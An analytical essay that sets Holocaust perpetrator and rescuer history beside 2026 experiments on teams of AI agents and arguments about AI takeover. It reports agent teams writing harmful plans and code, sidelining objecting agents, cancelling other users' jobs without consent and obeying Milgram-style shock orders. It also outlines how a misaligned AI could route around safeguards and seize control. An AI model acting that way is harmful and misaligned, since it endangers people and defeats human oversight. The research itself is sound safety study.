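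At daybreak on July 13, 1942, the commander of Police Battalion 101, Major Wilhelm Trapp, gathered his men outside the Polish village of Józefów. With tears in his eyes, he told them that they had orders to round up the village's 1,800 Jews, send the young men to a labor camp, and shoot the rest, about 1,500 women, children and old people. He said he didn't like the orders, but it might help the men to remember that bombs were falling on women and children in Germany. He then told them that any of the older men who did not feel up to the task could step out.

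One man stepped forward. His captain began to berate him, Trapp told the captain to be quiet, and ten or twelve others followed.

That is 2 to 3 percent of the battalion, although the figure overstates the men's willingness to kill. They had only moments to decide, the offer was for the older men, and many said afterwards that they hadn't heard it. More dropped out once the shooting began. Some asked their sergeants for other work, and some stayed around the trucks, trying to look busy. One shot an old woman and could not go on. Another asked to stop when he learned that his second victim was a mother from Kassel, in Germany. Each man in the first squads walked into the forest beside the person he was about to shoot, which left no doubt about what he was doing.

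Browning later estimated that 10 to 20 percent of the men assigned to the firing squads got out of shooting, and that at least 80 percent kept shooting until the Jews of Józefów were dead.

The men who refused did not suffer much for it. One lieutenant had said the day before that he could not take part in shooting unarmed women and children, and he was assigned to escort the laborers to Lublin instead. He later told Trapp that he would not join any more such actions without an explicit order, and asked for a transfer home. He got the transfer in November and was also promoted. Others had to do extra guard duty or were not promoted. A vengeful officer put one man in a firing squad after noticing that he had not yet shot anyone. None of this comes close to supporting the perpetrators' postwar claims that their orders were inescapable.

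But the refusals saved nobody, since enough other men were willing to shoot. By Browning's count, the battalion had shot at least 38,000 Jews by the end of 1943 and put about 45,000 more on trains to the Treblinka death camp. That is more than 160 victims for every man in the unit. The refusers also rarely challenged their comrades. They tended to say they were too weak for the work, which let the others think of themselves as strong.

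### Browning and Goldhagen

Browning's *Ordinary men*, the book that grew out of this research, attributes the killing mainly to careerism and peer pressure. Some of the best evidence comes from the men who refused. One said he was a craftsman with his own business at home, so he didn't mind if his police career went nowhere. The lieutenant, who owned a lumber firm, said much the same and pointed out that the two captains were young career policemen who "wanted to become something". Among those who shot, one said he had not wanted his comrades to think him a coward, and another, who had thought harder about it, said "I was cowardly."

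Browning also describes how the men gradually hardened. After Józefów the battalion mostly drove Jews out of ghettos and onto trains, and usually left the worst of the violence to auxiliaries whom the SS had recruited from prisoner-of-war camps. The policemen found this much easier than the first massacre. Decades later they still spoke of Józefów with horror, but described the ghetto clearings with detachment and said they had only stood in the cordon. The division of labor helped to numb them later on, but The Montréal Review's *Ordinary Men*, an extract from the book, points out that it could not have done so on the first day, when they were covered in their victims' blood.

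The political scientist Daniel Goldhagen studied the same unit and reached a very different conclusion in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996). He argued that German culture had long contained an "eliminationist" antisemitism, a belief that the Jews were a deadly enemy Germany had to get rid of. In his view, the policemen needed little pressure and could have refused, but didn't because they thought the killing was right. Goldhagen opens his book with one of the battalion's captains, who refused an order that his men sign a promise not to steal from Poles. The captain found the demand insulting to their honor. Goldhagen thinks a man who would defy his superiors over that could have defied them over mass murder if he had objected to it.

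Knowing what the men believed in 1942 would do much to settle the dispute, but they said almost nothing about antisemitism to their interrogators. Browning is tempted to draw a conclusion from this silence but decides that he can't. The men also had a legal reason to keep quiet, because racial hatred was one of the base motives that made a killing murder under German law. Letters and diaries from the time would be much better evidence than testimony given to a prosecutor twenty years later.

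If a specifically German hatred explains the killing, people from other countries who did the same work should have behaved differently. The auxiliaries, mostly Ukrainians, Lithuanians and Latvians, were at least as brutal as the policemen. This is only weak evidence against Goldhagen, because antisemitism was also common in their countries and the alternative to serving the SS was often starvation in a German camp. A small group of men from Luxembourg served in the battalion itself. Browning found no sign that they acted differently from the Germans, but the records contain very little about them.

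If the policemen were simply conforming, it should not have mattered much whom they had orders to kill. In September 1942, after the Polish resistance had killed a German sergeant, Trapp received an order to shoot 200 people in reprisal. His men shot 78 Poles in the village of Talcyn, and Trapp is said to have wept again. He took some care in selecting the Poles, but then exceeded the quota by having 180 Jews from a nearby ghetto shot. Browning remarks that Trapp no longer seemed to have any inhibitions about killing Jews. Policy may explain some of the difference, because the Germans still wanted Polish villagers to cooperate with them. But two months after Józefów, Trapp was clearly treating Jewish lives as less valuable than Polish ones.

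Browning's account better explains the tears, the heavy drinking and the man who fired his gun into the barracks ceiling during a nightmare, since people who are sure they are doing right don't usually need to drink so much. Goldhagen replies that the gore would have sickened anyone. He is more convincing when he argues that the pressure on the men was not very strong. In Milgram's laboratory, 30 percent of people went to the end when they had to hold the learner's hand on the shock plate. At Józefów, where nobody could doubt that the victims were dying, at least 80 percent went on. War, drink and loyalty to comrades must account for some of that gap. It is hard to believe, though, that most of these men would have shot 1,500 Hamburg Protestants to avoid extra guard duty.

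The two explanations are therefore easier to combine than the dispute over them suggests. The policemen could kill Jews without hating them enough to want to murder them, because they cared too little about Jews to risk their comrades' contempt by refusing.

### Denmark, October 1943

Germany occupied Denmark in April 1940 but let it keep its own government for more than three years. About 7,800 Jews lived there. Arendt devoted several pages of her book to them and thought every student of political science should read the story.

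Danish officials told the Germans that they would resign over any measures against the Jews. (Arendt also repeats the story that the king offered to be the first to wear a yellow star, which historians now regard as a legend.) In August 1943 dockers refused to repair German ships, strikes and riots spread, and the Germans declared martial law. Himmler thought the time had come to deport the Jews.

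General von Hannecken, the German military commander, refused to lend his troops for the operation, so police had to come from Germany. A few days before the raid, Georg Duckwitz, a German shipping expert, revealed the plan to Danish politicians, probably after a tip from Werner Best, the senior German official in the country. The politicians warned the Jewish leaders, who told their congregations at the New Year services. The police searched house by house on the night of October 1 and found 477 people. Best had told them at the last minute not to break into apartments, because the Danish police might intervene.

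Danes hid the rest, and during October fishing boats ferried them to neutral Sweden, which took them all in. Wealthy Danes paid most of the fares for those who couldn't afford them. Arendt counts 5,919 refugees, including 1,310 people she calls half-Jews and 686 non-Jewish spouses, and concludes that almost half of Denmark's Jews stayed behind in hiding. She seems to have misread her figures. Her three numbers add up to 7,915, and later historians estimate that about 7,200 Jews and 700 non-Jewish relatives escaped. So more than 90 percent of the Jews in Denmark reached Sweden. The Germans sent those they caught to the Theresienstadt ghetto, where Danish institutions constantly raised concerns on their behalf. Arendt reports that 48 of them died.

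Arendt was most interested in how the Germans behaved. She believed that Denmark was the only place where they had met open resistance based on principle, and that their famous toughness had "melted like butter in the sun". If she was right, people's values can recover as well as collapse. Officials who had taken mass murder for granted in Berlin stopped doing so after living for a few years among people who did not accept it.

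The evidence for this is weaker than she makes it sound. Some of it comes from Best's testimony at Nuremberg, where he had good reason to claim he had sabotaged the operation, and documents show that he had proposed it himself. He also had a local reason to want it to fail. Denmark supplied Germany with a lot of food, and his job was to keep the country quiet, which a bloody manhunt would have made much harder. He told Berlin that the aim had been to rid Denmark of Jews and that the country was now free of them. By the autumn of 1943, Germany had lost in North Africa and was retreating in Russia, so an intelligent Nazi could foresee being put on trial. Duckwitz, who took a serious personal risk, is a more convincing example of someone acting from conscience.

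However, resistance made the deportation harder for the Germans, and that would have influenced even officials who cared nothing for the Jews.

The Netherlands shows that the Danish rescue depended on more than people's decency. Dutch students went on strike when the Germans dismissed Jewish professors, and workers struck over the first arrests of Jews. Arendt thought the Dutch were relatively free of antisemitism, and they hid between 20,000 and 25,000 people. Yet three-quarters of the Jews in the country died. The Netherlands had a strong Nazi movement of its own, and informers betrayed about half of those in hiding. The Dutch may have been about as decent as the Danes, but unlike the Netherlands, Denmark had a functioning government, few collaborators and an escape route to Sweden, a few miles away by sea.

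### Whom the values covered

The Danish government refused to distinguish between Danish Jews and stateless refugees, a distinction that proved fatal elsewhere. About 1,400 of the Jews in Denmark were refugees from Germany whom the Danes had never allowed to become citizens or even to work. The Nazis expected Denmark to hand them over. The Danes answered that Germany had no claim to these people because it had made them stateless, and protected them along with the Danish Jews. In France and the Netherlands, hostility to Jews had centered on foreigners, which made it easier for the Germans to begin with them.

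Convinced antisemites outside Germany were often unwilling to go as far as murder. The Spanish government wanted to leave about 600 Jews with Spanish passports in German hands, and a Spanish diplomat in Berlin said, "If only one could be sure they wouldn't be liquidated." He was prejudiced against Jews and wanted to be rid of these 600, but he was uneasy about having them killed.

It is hard to tell how far the policemen of Battalion 101 still saw Jews as people, and the dispute about shared values depends on this. The reply to the objection is that people who held shared values still created catastrophes. That is true of the engineers and managers who launched Challenger, who plainly wanted the crew to live. But if the policemen had stopped counting Jews as people, their case doesn't support the reply in the same way. It would be an example of a value that did not extend to the victims,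 which is when we should expect a catastrophe if the objection is right.

Most of these men would probably have said, sincerely, that they opposed killing women and children. Trapp relied on that belief when he mentioned the bombs falling on German families. He expected his men to be angry about the bombing, and he used that anger to help them shoot Jewish families.

The evidence from Józefów is mixed on whether the men still recognized their victims as people. They mostly avoided shooting infants that morning, despite their orders, and the lieutenant who refused was the only one to mention that he had known many Jews before the war. This suggests that some of them did. Their distress is weaker evidence, because a man can feel sick at the sight of blood and sorry for himself without feeling anything for the person he has shot. Trapp's remark to his driver, that if this was ever avenged on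 earth then "have mercy on us Germans", expresses fear at least as much as guilt. One man admitted that it had not occurred to him until years later that what he had done was wrong.

Much of the men's indifference came after the first massacre, at Józefów, and the killing probably helped to produce it. That first morning is therefore the closest the Holocaust comes to a case of ordinary people doing something monstrous while they still had some feeling that it was monstrous. A few months later, when the same men were searching the forests for Jews in hiding and shooting everyone they found, that description no longer fit most of them.

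This is also a problem for the objection, whose first premise is that nearly everyone in a human organization holds these values. The massacre at Józefów came only nine years after Hitler became chancellor, and the killers were already adults when he took office. If a government can so quickly stop its citizens' consciences from protecting a group of people, that protection depends on politics as well as human nature. Some individuals' consciences still protected Jews. Anton Schmid, a German sergeant whom Arendt admired, rescued about 250 Jews over several months until the army caught and executed him.

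There were too few people like him to interrupt the killing. Browning estimates that 75 to 80 percent of the Holocaust's eventual victims were still alive in mid-March 1942, and that the same proportion were dead eleven months later. Himmler did not order a halt until the autumn of 1944, when Germany was plainly losing the war, and the Allied armies finally ended the killing.

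## Teams of AI models that behave well alone

Historians can only guess how much the men of Police Battalion 101 cared about their victims, and how fast that changed once the killing began. With AI models, researchers can hold this constant by giving a task to one copy of a trained model and then to a team of copies. Every copy has had the same training, so if the team behaves consistently worse, the cause is probably how the researchers organized it.

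The models in these experiments work as agents, meaning they can write and run programs and send messages as well as answer questions. Most are versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, which trains them to follow a published statement of values it calls a constitution.

### A consulting firm and a software team

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks that each set a business goal against an ethical one. In ten, a client asked a consulting firm for a profitable plan. The researchers based these on cases in which American federal agencies had penalized companies, such as Volkswagen for cheating on emissions tests. In the other two, a software team had to write a program that recommended news articles or decided which hospital patients to treat.

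The consulting firm consisted of agents with roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern. They emailed one another, and one wrote the final proposal. The researchers also gave the single agent a list of the roles and asked it to simulate the firm's discussions, so that role-playing would not explain the results.

Other AI models then graded each proposal from 1 to 7 on eight questions drawn from the constitution, such as whether the proposal discriminated against anyone. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams, partly because they refused more often and refusals got very high marks. Without refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also rated the teams' proposals lower, at an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for single agents. The raters were paid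 members of the public, and each proposal had only one rater.

In one scenario, a bank wanted more profit from its loans and mentioned that poor and minority borrowers were especially profitable because they often refinanced or paid late fees. A single agent refused to help target vulnerable people and suggested fairer products, but a team of agents proposed marketing to areas where households earned less than $45,000. Some of the team's members had raised ethical concerns, and the team responded by adding a plan to document its business reasons in case regulators asked.

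Some agents on the teams refused to take part. The other agents stopped emailing them and passed their work to agents who were still cooperating, so a refusal was less likely to reach the agent writing the proposal. Nobody had to overrule the objectors, whose refusals made as little difference as those at Józefów.

The software teams failed in another way. In one run of the news task, an agent wrote in the project's documentation that the system would minimize misinformation, but a different agent wrote ranking code that put the articles most likely to be false at the top. That agent may have mistaken the ranking for a list of articles to check, and the failure looks more like a misunderstanding than a moral choice. Misinformation made up 88 percent of the team's 50 recommendations, compared with 20 percent for a single agent.

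The gap varies by model and task. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it almost disappeared in the consultancy and hospital tasks but stayed the same size in the news task. OpenAI's models showed no general gap, but this was because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini agents often failed to format their emails correctly.

### Twenty-eight patients with sepsis

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, examined the hospital task more closely. The agents had to write a program that decided from a patient's record whether to discharge the patient or treat them for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and according to the instructions, a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

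No program could catch 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost within $1,000 per patient. The test used 100 patient records, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95 percent meant treating at least 27 people. Treating exactly 27 and discharging the other 73 would cost (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient. Treating *n* patients costs an average of 500 + 35*n* dollars, which stays within $1,000 only if *n* is 14 or less. A program that kept to the budget would therefore discharge at least 14 people with sepsis without treating them.

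The single agent did the whole job. In the basic team, a project manager agent split the job into eight parts and gave each to a different coding agent. The coding agents shared a workspace but could not message one another. For the sepsis task, the safety score was the percentage of cases the finished program caught. For the news task, it was the percentage of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

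| Model | Fall in safety score from single agent to team, sepsis (points) | Fall, news (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, fell the most on one task and the least on the other, so a developer could not have predicted either result from the other. The results also depend on the details of the set-up, since Opus 4.1 lost about 15 points on sepsis in Shen and colleagues' version of the experiment but only 5 here.

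The Mythos Preview teams did very badly on sepsis. The best arrangement of the same agents scored 84 points higher than the basic team, and since no score can exceed 100, the basic team must have averaged 16 percent or less. That is four or five of the 28 patients, about as many as a program would catch by treating 14 people at random, which the budget allowed. The single agent can't have averaged more than about 75 percent, so it missed the target as well. A competent agent that cared only about money could have caught many more cases within the budget, so saving money doesn't explain most of the missed patients. The team had built a bad program, and none of its agents had fixed it.

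### Diffusion of responsibility

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to do less about a harm because others could also act. The idea comes from research on bystanders, including a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané. Students talked over an intercom from separate rooms and heard one of the group apparently have a seizure. The other voices were recordings. Before the seizure ended, 85 percent of the students who thought nobody else could hear went for help, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others were listening. Many who stayed in their rooms were visibly worried, trembling and asking whether the victim was all right.

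If five bystanders each have a 31 percent chance of helping, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84 percent. This is almost the same as for one person alone, so on these figures diffusion of responsibility cancels the benefit of more bystanders but doesn't leave the victim worse off. The AI teams did worse than a single agent, probably because they had also divided up the work. All of Darley and Latané's students heard the seizure, whereas an agent that wrote one part of the sepsis program might never see the whole program miss a patient.

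To measure this, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts of every run and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real patient records, whether any had noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and whether any had then tried to fix it. Some agents that noticed the harm left it to a colleague, argued that it didn't need fixing, or ignored it. With Mythos Preview, teams took all three steps less often than single agents did.

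Across the five models, single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams. The unexplained gap shrank to 18 points when the researchers accounted for testing, to 17 when they added noticing, and to 4 when they added attempts at repair. Together, the three steps account for 84 percent of the gap. The researchers assigned agents to teams at random but could not assign these behaviors, so the results do not prove that diffusion of responsibility caused the failures.

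On the news task, the same three steps explained only 16 percent of the gap, and even that could be due to chance. Agents noticed the harm in about 7 percent of the team runs, compared with 27 percent on the sepsis task. Srinivasan and colleagues haven't identified what else made the news teams worse.

### Who was in charge of safety

Several obvious remedies did little, and none reliably closed the gap. The researchers had reviewers approve each part of the program, and in some versions told them to consider the safety of the whole system. They told coders to report any concern to the project manager. They also tried telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix problems wherever they arose.

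Giving nearly the same instruction to just one coder worked much better on sepsis. This safety lead could change any file and had to make sure the finished program was safe. The most reliable arrangement combined a lead with a safety specification that the project manager wrote before dividing the work. The table shows the average gain in safety score over the basic team, from Srinivasan and colleagues' pooled results.

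| Arrangement | Gain on sepsis (points) | Gain on news (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Written specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| One agent working alone | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The contrast between one responsible agent and eight is the experiment's best evidence for diffusion of responsibility, since every agent had permission to fix anything. The specification seems to have worked differently, probably just by making agents more cautious, since it hardly changed how often they tested the program or noticed harm. On the news task, the lead achieved almost nothing without the specification.

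The researchers also tried adding an ethics lead to the consulting firm, with Opus 4.1. This agent was outside the ordinary chain of delegation and had authority over the team, and it raised the team's ethics score above a single agent's. The engineers at Sandia who made American nuclear weapons safer had a similar position.

### Agents that work for different people

The agents on these teams had a common goal, but people in real organizations also look after their own unit or client. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, created similarly narrow interests by giving each agent a different user to serve. They tested five models from three developers in four settings where the users had to share something, and compared the teams with a single coordinator that served everyone.

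In one setting, researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The coordinator running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 percent of the best possible result, while the team achieved 30 percent. With Claude Sonnet 5, the coordinator achieved 32 percent and the team 12 percent. Many agents on large teams never did anything. As the teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent, or from about 2.6 active agents per team to 1.6. This is a worse result than the bystander experiment would suggest.

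In another setting, patients' agents had to get urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. When the relevant facts arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams succeeded for 70 percent of patients and the coordinator for 85 percent. Lack of information explains only some of the teams' failures. In 57 percent of them, the agent handling the case had all the facts when it last acted, and it often booked a later day rather than move someone's routine appointment. Instructions that forbade agents to give urgent patients alternatives in place of the appointments they needed raised the teams' success across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, compared with 84.3 percent for the coordinator.

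The third setting involved group orders and bookings in which one user had a particular request, sometimes for a medical reason. Another agent often placed the order before reading the message about the request. When the researchers blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73 percent of the Opus 5 runs that had failed succeeded, compared with 46 percent when the runs were repeated without the block.

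These were failures of coordination, and the researchers scored how well the group performed, not whether it acted ethically. But an agent that misses a message about someone's medication could hurt that person even if it cares about them. The models also differed in how they treated one another. Agents built on OpenAI's GPT models or Alibaba's Qwen canceled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so the more considerate model was at a disadvantage on that measure.

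### Obedience experiments on language models

Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026), in *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, gave 11 models the role of the teacher in Milgram's experiment. The experimenter and the learner followed a script, and the shock machine had 12 buttons. In the version closest to Milgram's, three models pressed the last button in 15, 20 and 28 of their 30 trials, and the other eight pressed it at most once each. Overall, the models pressed the last button in 65 of 330 trials, or 20 percent, while 65 percent of Milgram's first participants went to the end.

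Small changes to the history that models could see made some of them much more obedient. DeepSeek-V3 never gave the final shock when it could see its earlier comments. When the researchers deleted those comments and left only a list of whether it had given or refused each shock, it gave the final shock in 18 of 30 trials. Seeing its own expressions of doubt had apparently helped it stop.

The software also accepted only replies that began with the right word. Replies from OpenAI's two models in particular often did not, probably because the models were refusing in their own words. The software discarded these replies and prompted the model again, and sometimes the model then pressed the button. Nobody had designed the system to override refusals, just as Thiokol's purpose in muting its telephone line was not to hide its engineers' objections.

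Another experiment found much more obedience. In CTech's *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*, Ziv Ben-Zion of the University of Haifa describes 80 runs with two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi. In 79 percent of the runs, the agent went to 450 volts, and afterwards the agents rated the stronger shocks as less moral. But when a model refused because it was an AI, the researchers told it to imagine that it was human, which made the experiment more like role-play. The models' training data surely also included many descriptions of Milgram's study, so they may have reproduced its outcome. The version of Kimi that Pihlakas and Dagohoy tested never gave the final shock in 240 trials, so the result depends heavily on the model version or the set-up.

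It is also unclear whether authority influences models as it does people. In Milgram's experiments, people's obedience depended heavily on who gave the orders and whether he was in the room. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) reports that agents were more likely to grant an unsafe request from an agent of higher status. But in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), eight models conformed about as often to a norm a few people had mentioned casually as to an order from top management.

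### How much the organization explains

In one respect, these experiments support the reply to the objection better than any historical case. Careerism and fear of punishment help to explain what people did at Józefów and, perhaps, at NASA. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that an AI agent has nothing to gain or lose. Yet dividing the work among agents was enough for teams to let hypothetical patients die when a single agent would have treated them.

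The experiments show that this can happen but not how often. The researchers chose tasks in which the two goals conflicted, and they used the single agent's behavior as the standard, which is sometimes crude. In Shen and colleagues' sepsis task, single agents running on Opus 4.5 mostly wrote simple programs that treated everyone, which saves every patient at four times the permitted cost. Teams tried more ways of choosing whom to treat, and some of their lower scores reflect honest attempts at a task that could not be done.

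The illnesses were not real, and the agents may have realized this. The same doubt applies to the AI war games. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and several researchers behind the team experiments work for Anthropic.

Copies of one model may also be a poor substitute for a group of people. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that had to choose between two services or wait. They got less done when all nine saw the same random number than when each saw a different one, although they chose each service about equally often in both cases. Agents this similar can all make the same mistake at once. A human crew is more likely to include someone who sees things differently from the captain, as Arkhipov did.

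A model's moral judgments may change in a group even though its training stays the same. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, found that models accepted harming someone for the greater good more readily when they discussed moral dilemmas in groups than when they considered them alone. Human groups shift in the same direction. So discussion can change which of a model's values prevails.

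These resemblances to people may be imitation, because language models learn from human writing, which is full of bystanders and obedient subordinates. If so, the agents' failures are not independent evidence that organizations can override their members' good values, and an AI with a very different origin might not fail in the same ways. Imitation could explain why an agent made excuses for a harm it had seen, but it is a less likely explanation when an agent never saw the harm because its part of the program was working. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that training may also contribute, since developers teach models to stick to their instructions, often for good safety reasons.

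Their data also allow a rough comparison between the effects of the model and the organization. On sepsis, the choice of model explained 5 percent of the variation in safety scores, and how the researchers organized the agents explained another 16 percent. On the news task, the model explained 24 percent and the organization 6 percent. All five models came from one developer that was trying to give them similar values, so the comparison doesn't cover the large differences in values that the objection is about.

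Other experiments varied the agents' values more. Shen and colleagues created 90 simulated consulting firms in which some agents had instructions to ignore ethics. A firm's ethics score rose with the number of agents without those instructions, and even a few agents with them lowered it. Fortune (2026) reports on simulated societies that each ran on a different company's model. Agents in the Gemini society committed 683 crimes in 15 days. The GPT-5-mini society had two crimes but lasted seven days because its agents neglected their own survival. The models differed in ability as well as values, so the crime counts are weak evidence by themselves.

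The remedy that worked best on sepsis also depended on values. Srinivasan and colleagues made one agent responsible for safety and let it change any file, and that agent always ran on a model trained to care about people's welfare. An agent in that role that cared only about the hospital's budget would have had the same power.

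## What alien goals would add

With alien goals, the safety lead on the sepsis task might have done worse than neglect the patients, because people could have been in the way of those goals. The Holocaust counts in favor of the objection, because it was the only historical case whose leaders wanted the deaths, and it killed far more people than any of the others.

### Companies and paperclip maximizers

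Arbital's comparison of companies with a paperclip maximizer is mostly a list of the maximizer's advantages. The maximizer could improve its own thinking, act before people had time to react, invent tactics no human has imagined, and run more and more copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. Only the last item concerns motive: the maximizer really would try to kill everyone and turn everything within reach into paperclips.

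Human organizations are a poor comparison for superhuman AI mainly because of the difference in ability. The police could probably deal with a company whose entire staff wanted to turn the world into paperclips, but an AI that could outthink every government might be dangerous even if its goals were only slightly wrong. Someone can therefore be right that accident research is a poor guide to superhuman AI and still overestimate how much officers' consciences have protected us.

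Arbital also attributes much of companies' restraint to outside pressure. A company has to deal with rivals, governments and a public at least as clever as it is, and much of the pressure falls on managers personally. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, it would keep much of the benefit, while the people who arranged the murder would risk prison. That risk could deter even a manager with no conscience. An AI can't be imprisoned. Its developers can retrain it or shut it down, but this threat restrains only an AI that expects them to catch it.

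Companies also struggle to pursue a single goal, because their employees want different things and hardly any would do whatever it took to keep the company alive. The armed forces are similarly divided, which is sometimes useful. Eisenhower's science adviser scrutinized SIOP-62, the US nuclear war plan, partly because the navy was jealous of the air force. Perfectly cooperative copies of one AI would have no such jealousies, so none would have a selfish reason to report the others.

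### An accident does not try again

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current training methods will produce AI with alien goals. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it by default.

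Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who disagrees with them on important points, sets out their reasoning in a 2025 essay. Developers don't write an AI's goals. They train it until it behaves well, which leaves it with a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce good behavior in training. At least one of these many drives is likely to be open-ended, so the AI could always satisfy it slightly better with "a little more matter and energy". A more capable AI also has options that its training never covered, and its drives may lead it to choose unexpected ones. For example, evolution favored people who reproduced, but people later invented condoms. Control over the world would help satisfy almost any open-ended drive, so the AI would have a reason to take it.

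An AI with alien goals can learn from a safeguard that blocks it and try another route. Researchers call this the problem of the nearest unblocked neighbor. If developers train an AI not to lie, for example, it may find a way to seize power without lying. Hardware faults can't adapt in this way. Once engineers had changed the message format, the faulty chip that had put false missiles on SAC's screens could not find another way to do it. Similarly, NASA's new booster joint never destroyed a shuttle.

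German officials in Denmark behaved like this when they replaced the troops that the army refused to lend with police.

A made-up example shows how much persistence could matter. Suppose there are 20 routes to a disaster, and the safeguard on each has a 95 percent chance of holding, independently of the others. An accident that takes one route gets through 5 percent of the time. An agent that can try all 20 has a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one open. But this assumes that failed attempts have no consequences for it. If people notice half of its failures and shut it down the first time they notice one, its chance of success drops to just under 10 percent. So even against an enemy, a lot depends on whether the organization notices warnings and acts on them, which NASA and NORAD often found hard.

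A critic in Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions. The first, how hard AI is to align, is about the AI's goals. The other two are whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity and what will happen before anyone builds superhuman AI.

### A model with invented numbers

A simple model shows how much it could matter whether someone steps in. Its numbers are illustrative and do not estimate the risk of nuclear war or of AI.

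Suppose serious alarms come at random, one per decade on average, and each time someone stops the disaster with probability *s*. The chance of at least one disaster in 80 years is 1 − e^(−8(1 − *s*)). The last column of the table shows the result if exactly one alarm comes every decade.

| Chance that someone stops each disaster | Risk over 80 years, alarms at random | Risk over 80 years, one alarm per decade |
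|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8% | 8% |
| 90% | 55% | 57% |
| 50% | 98% | 99.6% |

This gives some support to people who rely on human restraint. If officers' consciences raise the chance of stopping a potential disaster from 90 to 99 percent, they cut the risk of a disaster over 80 years from 55 percent to 8 percent. We could easily miss that difference in the historical record, because a force that stops only 90 percent of potential disasters still has a 45 percent chance of getting through those 80 years without one.

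The number of alarms matters as much as the chance of stopping each one. Ten alarms per decade, each with a 99 percent chance of being stopped, are about as dangerous as one alarm per decade with a 90 percent chance. An organization that keeps its forces on hair-trigger alert can therefore cause enough alarms to cancel out the protection its officers' consciences provide.

The model also assumes that nothing changes for 80 years. If people have a 90 percent chance of stopping each disaster, and repair the causes well enough to halve the rate of alarms every decade, the risk falls from 55 percent to 18 percent. The risk could instead rise if an agent keeps causing the alarms and learns from each one. If its chance of getting past everyone stays at 1 percent, the risk is 8 percent. If that chance starts at 1 percent and doubles every decade until it reaches 100 percent in the eighth, the risk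 is about 90 percent. The possibility that an agent with alien goals could learn from near misses is the strongest reason to think that such goals would make a decisive difference.

A separate problem is that requiring several decision-makers to agree adds no protection if they are all copies of one AI. If three officers must all agree before a missile can fire, and each would independently agree to a mistaken launch with a probability of 0.3, all three would agree 0.3³ of the time, or 2.7 percent. Three identical copies of an AI with the same probability would all agree 30 percent of the time, because whatever convinces one convinces the others.

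The opposite holds if any one of the three officers can launch alone. Independent officers would then launch 66 percent of the time (1 − 0.7³), while identical copies would still launch only 30 percent of the time. But organizations require several people to agree before launching nuclear weapons because they don't want one person to be able to do it alone.

Real officers and real copies of an AI model both fall between these extremes. Officers share training and may be looking at the same faulty screen, while a model's answers usually contain some randomness. Correlated failure also doesn't require alien goals, since three copies that care deeply about human life can all be wrong about whether an attack is real.

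### Whether safe motives have to be human

Carlsmith accepts that AI motives may well turn out strange, but he doubts that this dooms everyone. By "alien" he means motives built from concepts that humans don't have. By that definition, even a true paperclip maximizer could have human-like motives, since people know what a paperclip is. His argument is still relevant to alien goals in general, because he asks what an AI would need to want to be safe.

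Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares demand too much. An AI's values would have to be almost exactly right if developers wanted to hand it the universe and let it pursue its preferred future without restraint. Carlsmith would rather have an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power. It would judge its own actions, as an honest person does who won't tell a lie even to prevent five later ones. Similarly, the people who refused to continue in Milgram's laboratory didn't need a theory of the ideal future. They only had to be unwilling to press the next switch.

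Carlsmith illustrates the difference with pictures of cats. A program can recognize cats reliably even if it processes images in an inhuman way and a few trick pictures fool it. Small flaws in its idea of a cat would matter much more if someone asked it to produce the most cat-like image possible. Carlsmith thinks turning down a chance to take over the world is more like recognizing a cat. An AI might have a concept he calls "schmonesty", which matches honesty in all its training but differs in some odd cases. The mismatch would be dangerous only if one of those cases involved a real opportunity to do serious harm.

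He also thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares treat taking over the world as having almost no downside for an AI. An AI with a mild interest in power might not attempt it if it disliked the available methods or feared getting caught. Ordinary criminals reason this way, and people can use such concerns to influence the AI's decision as long as it isn't vastly more capable than they are.

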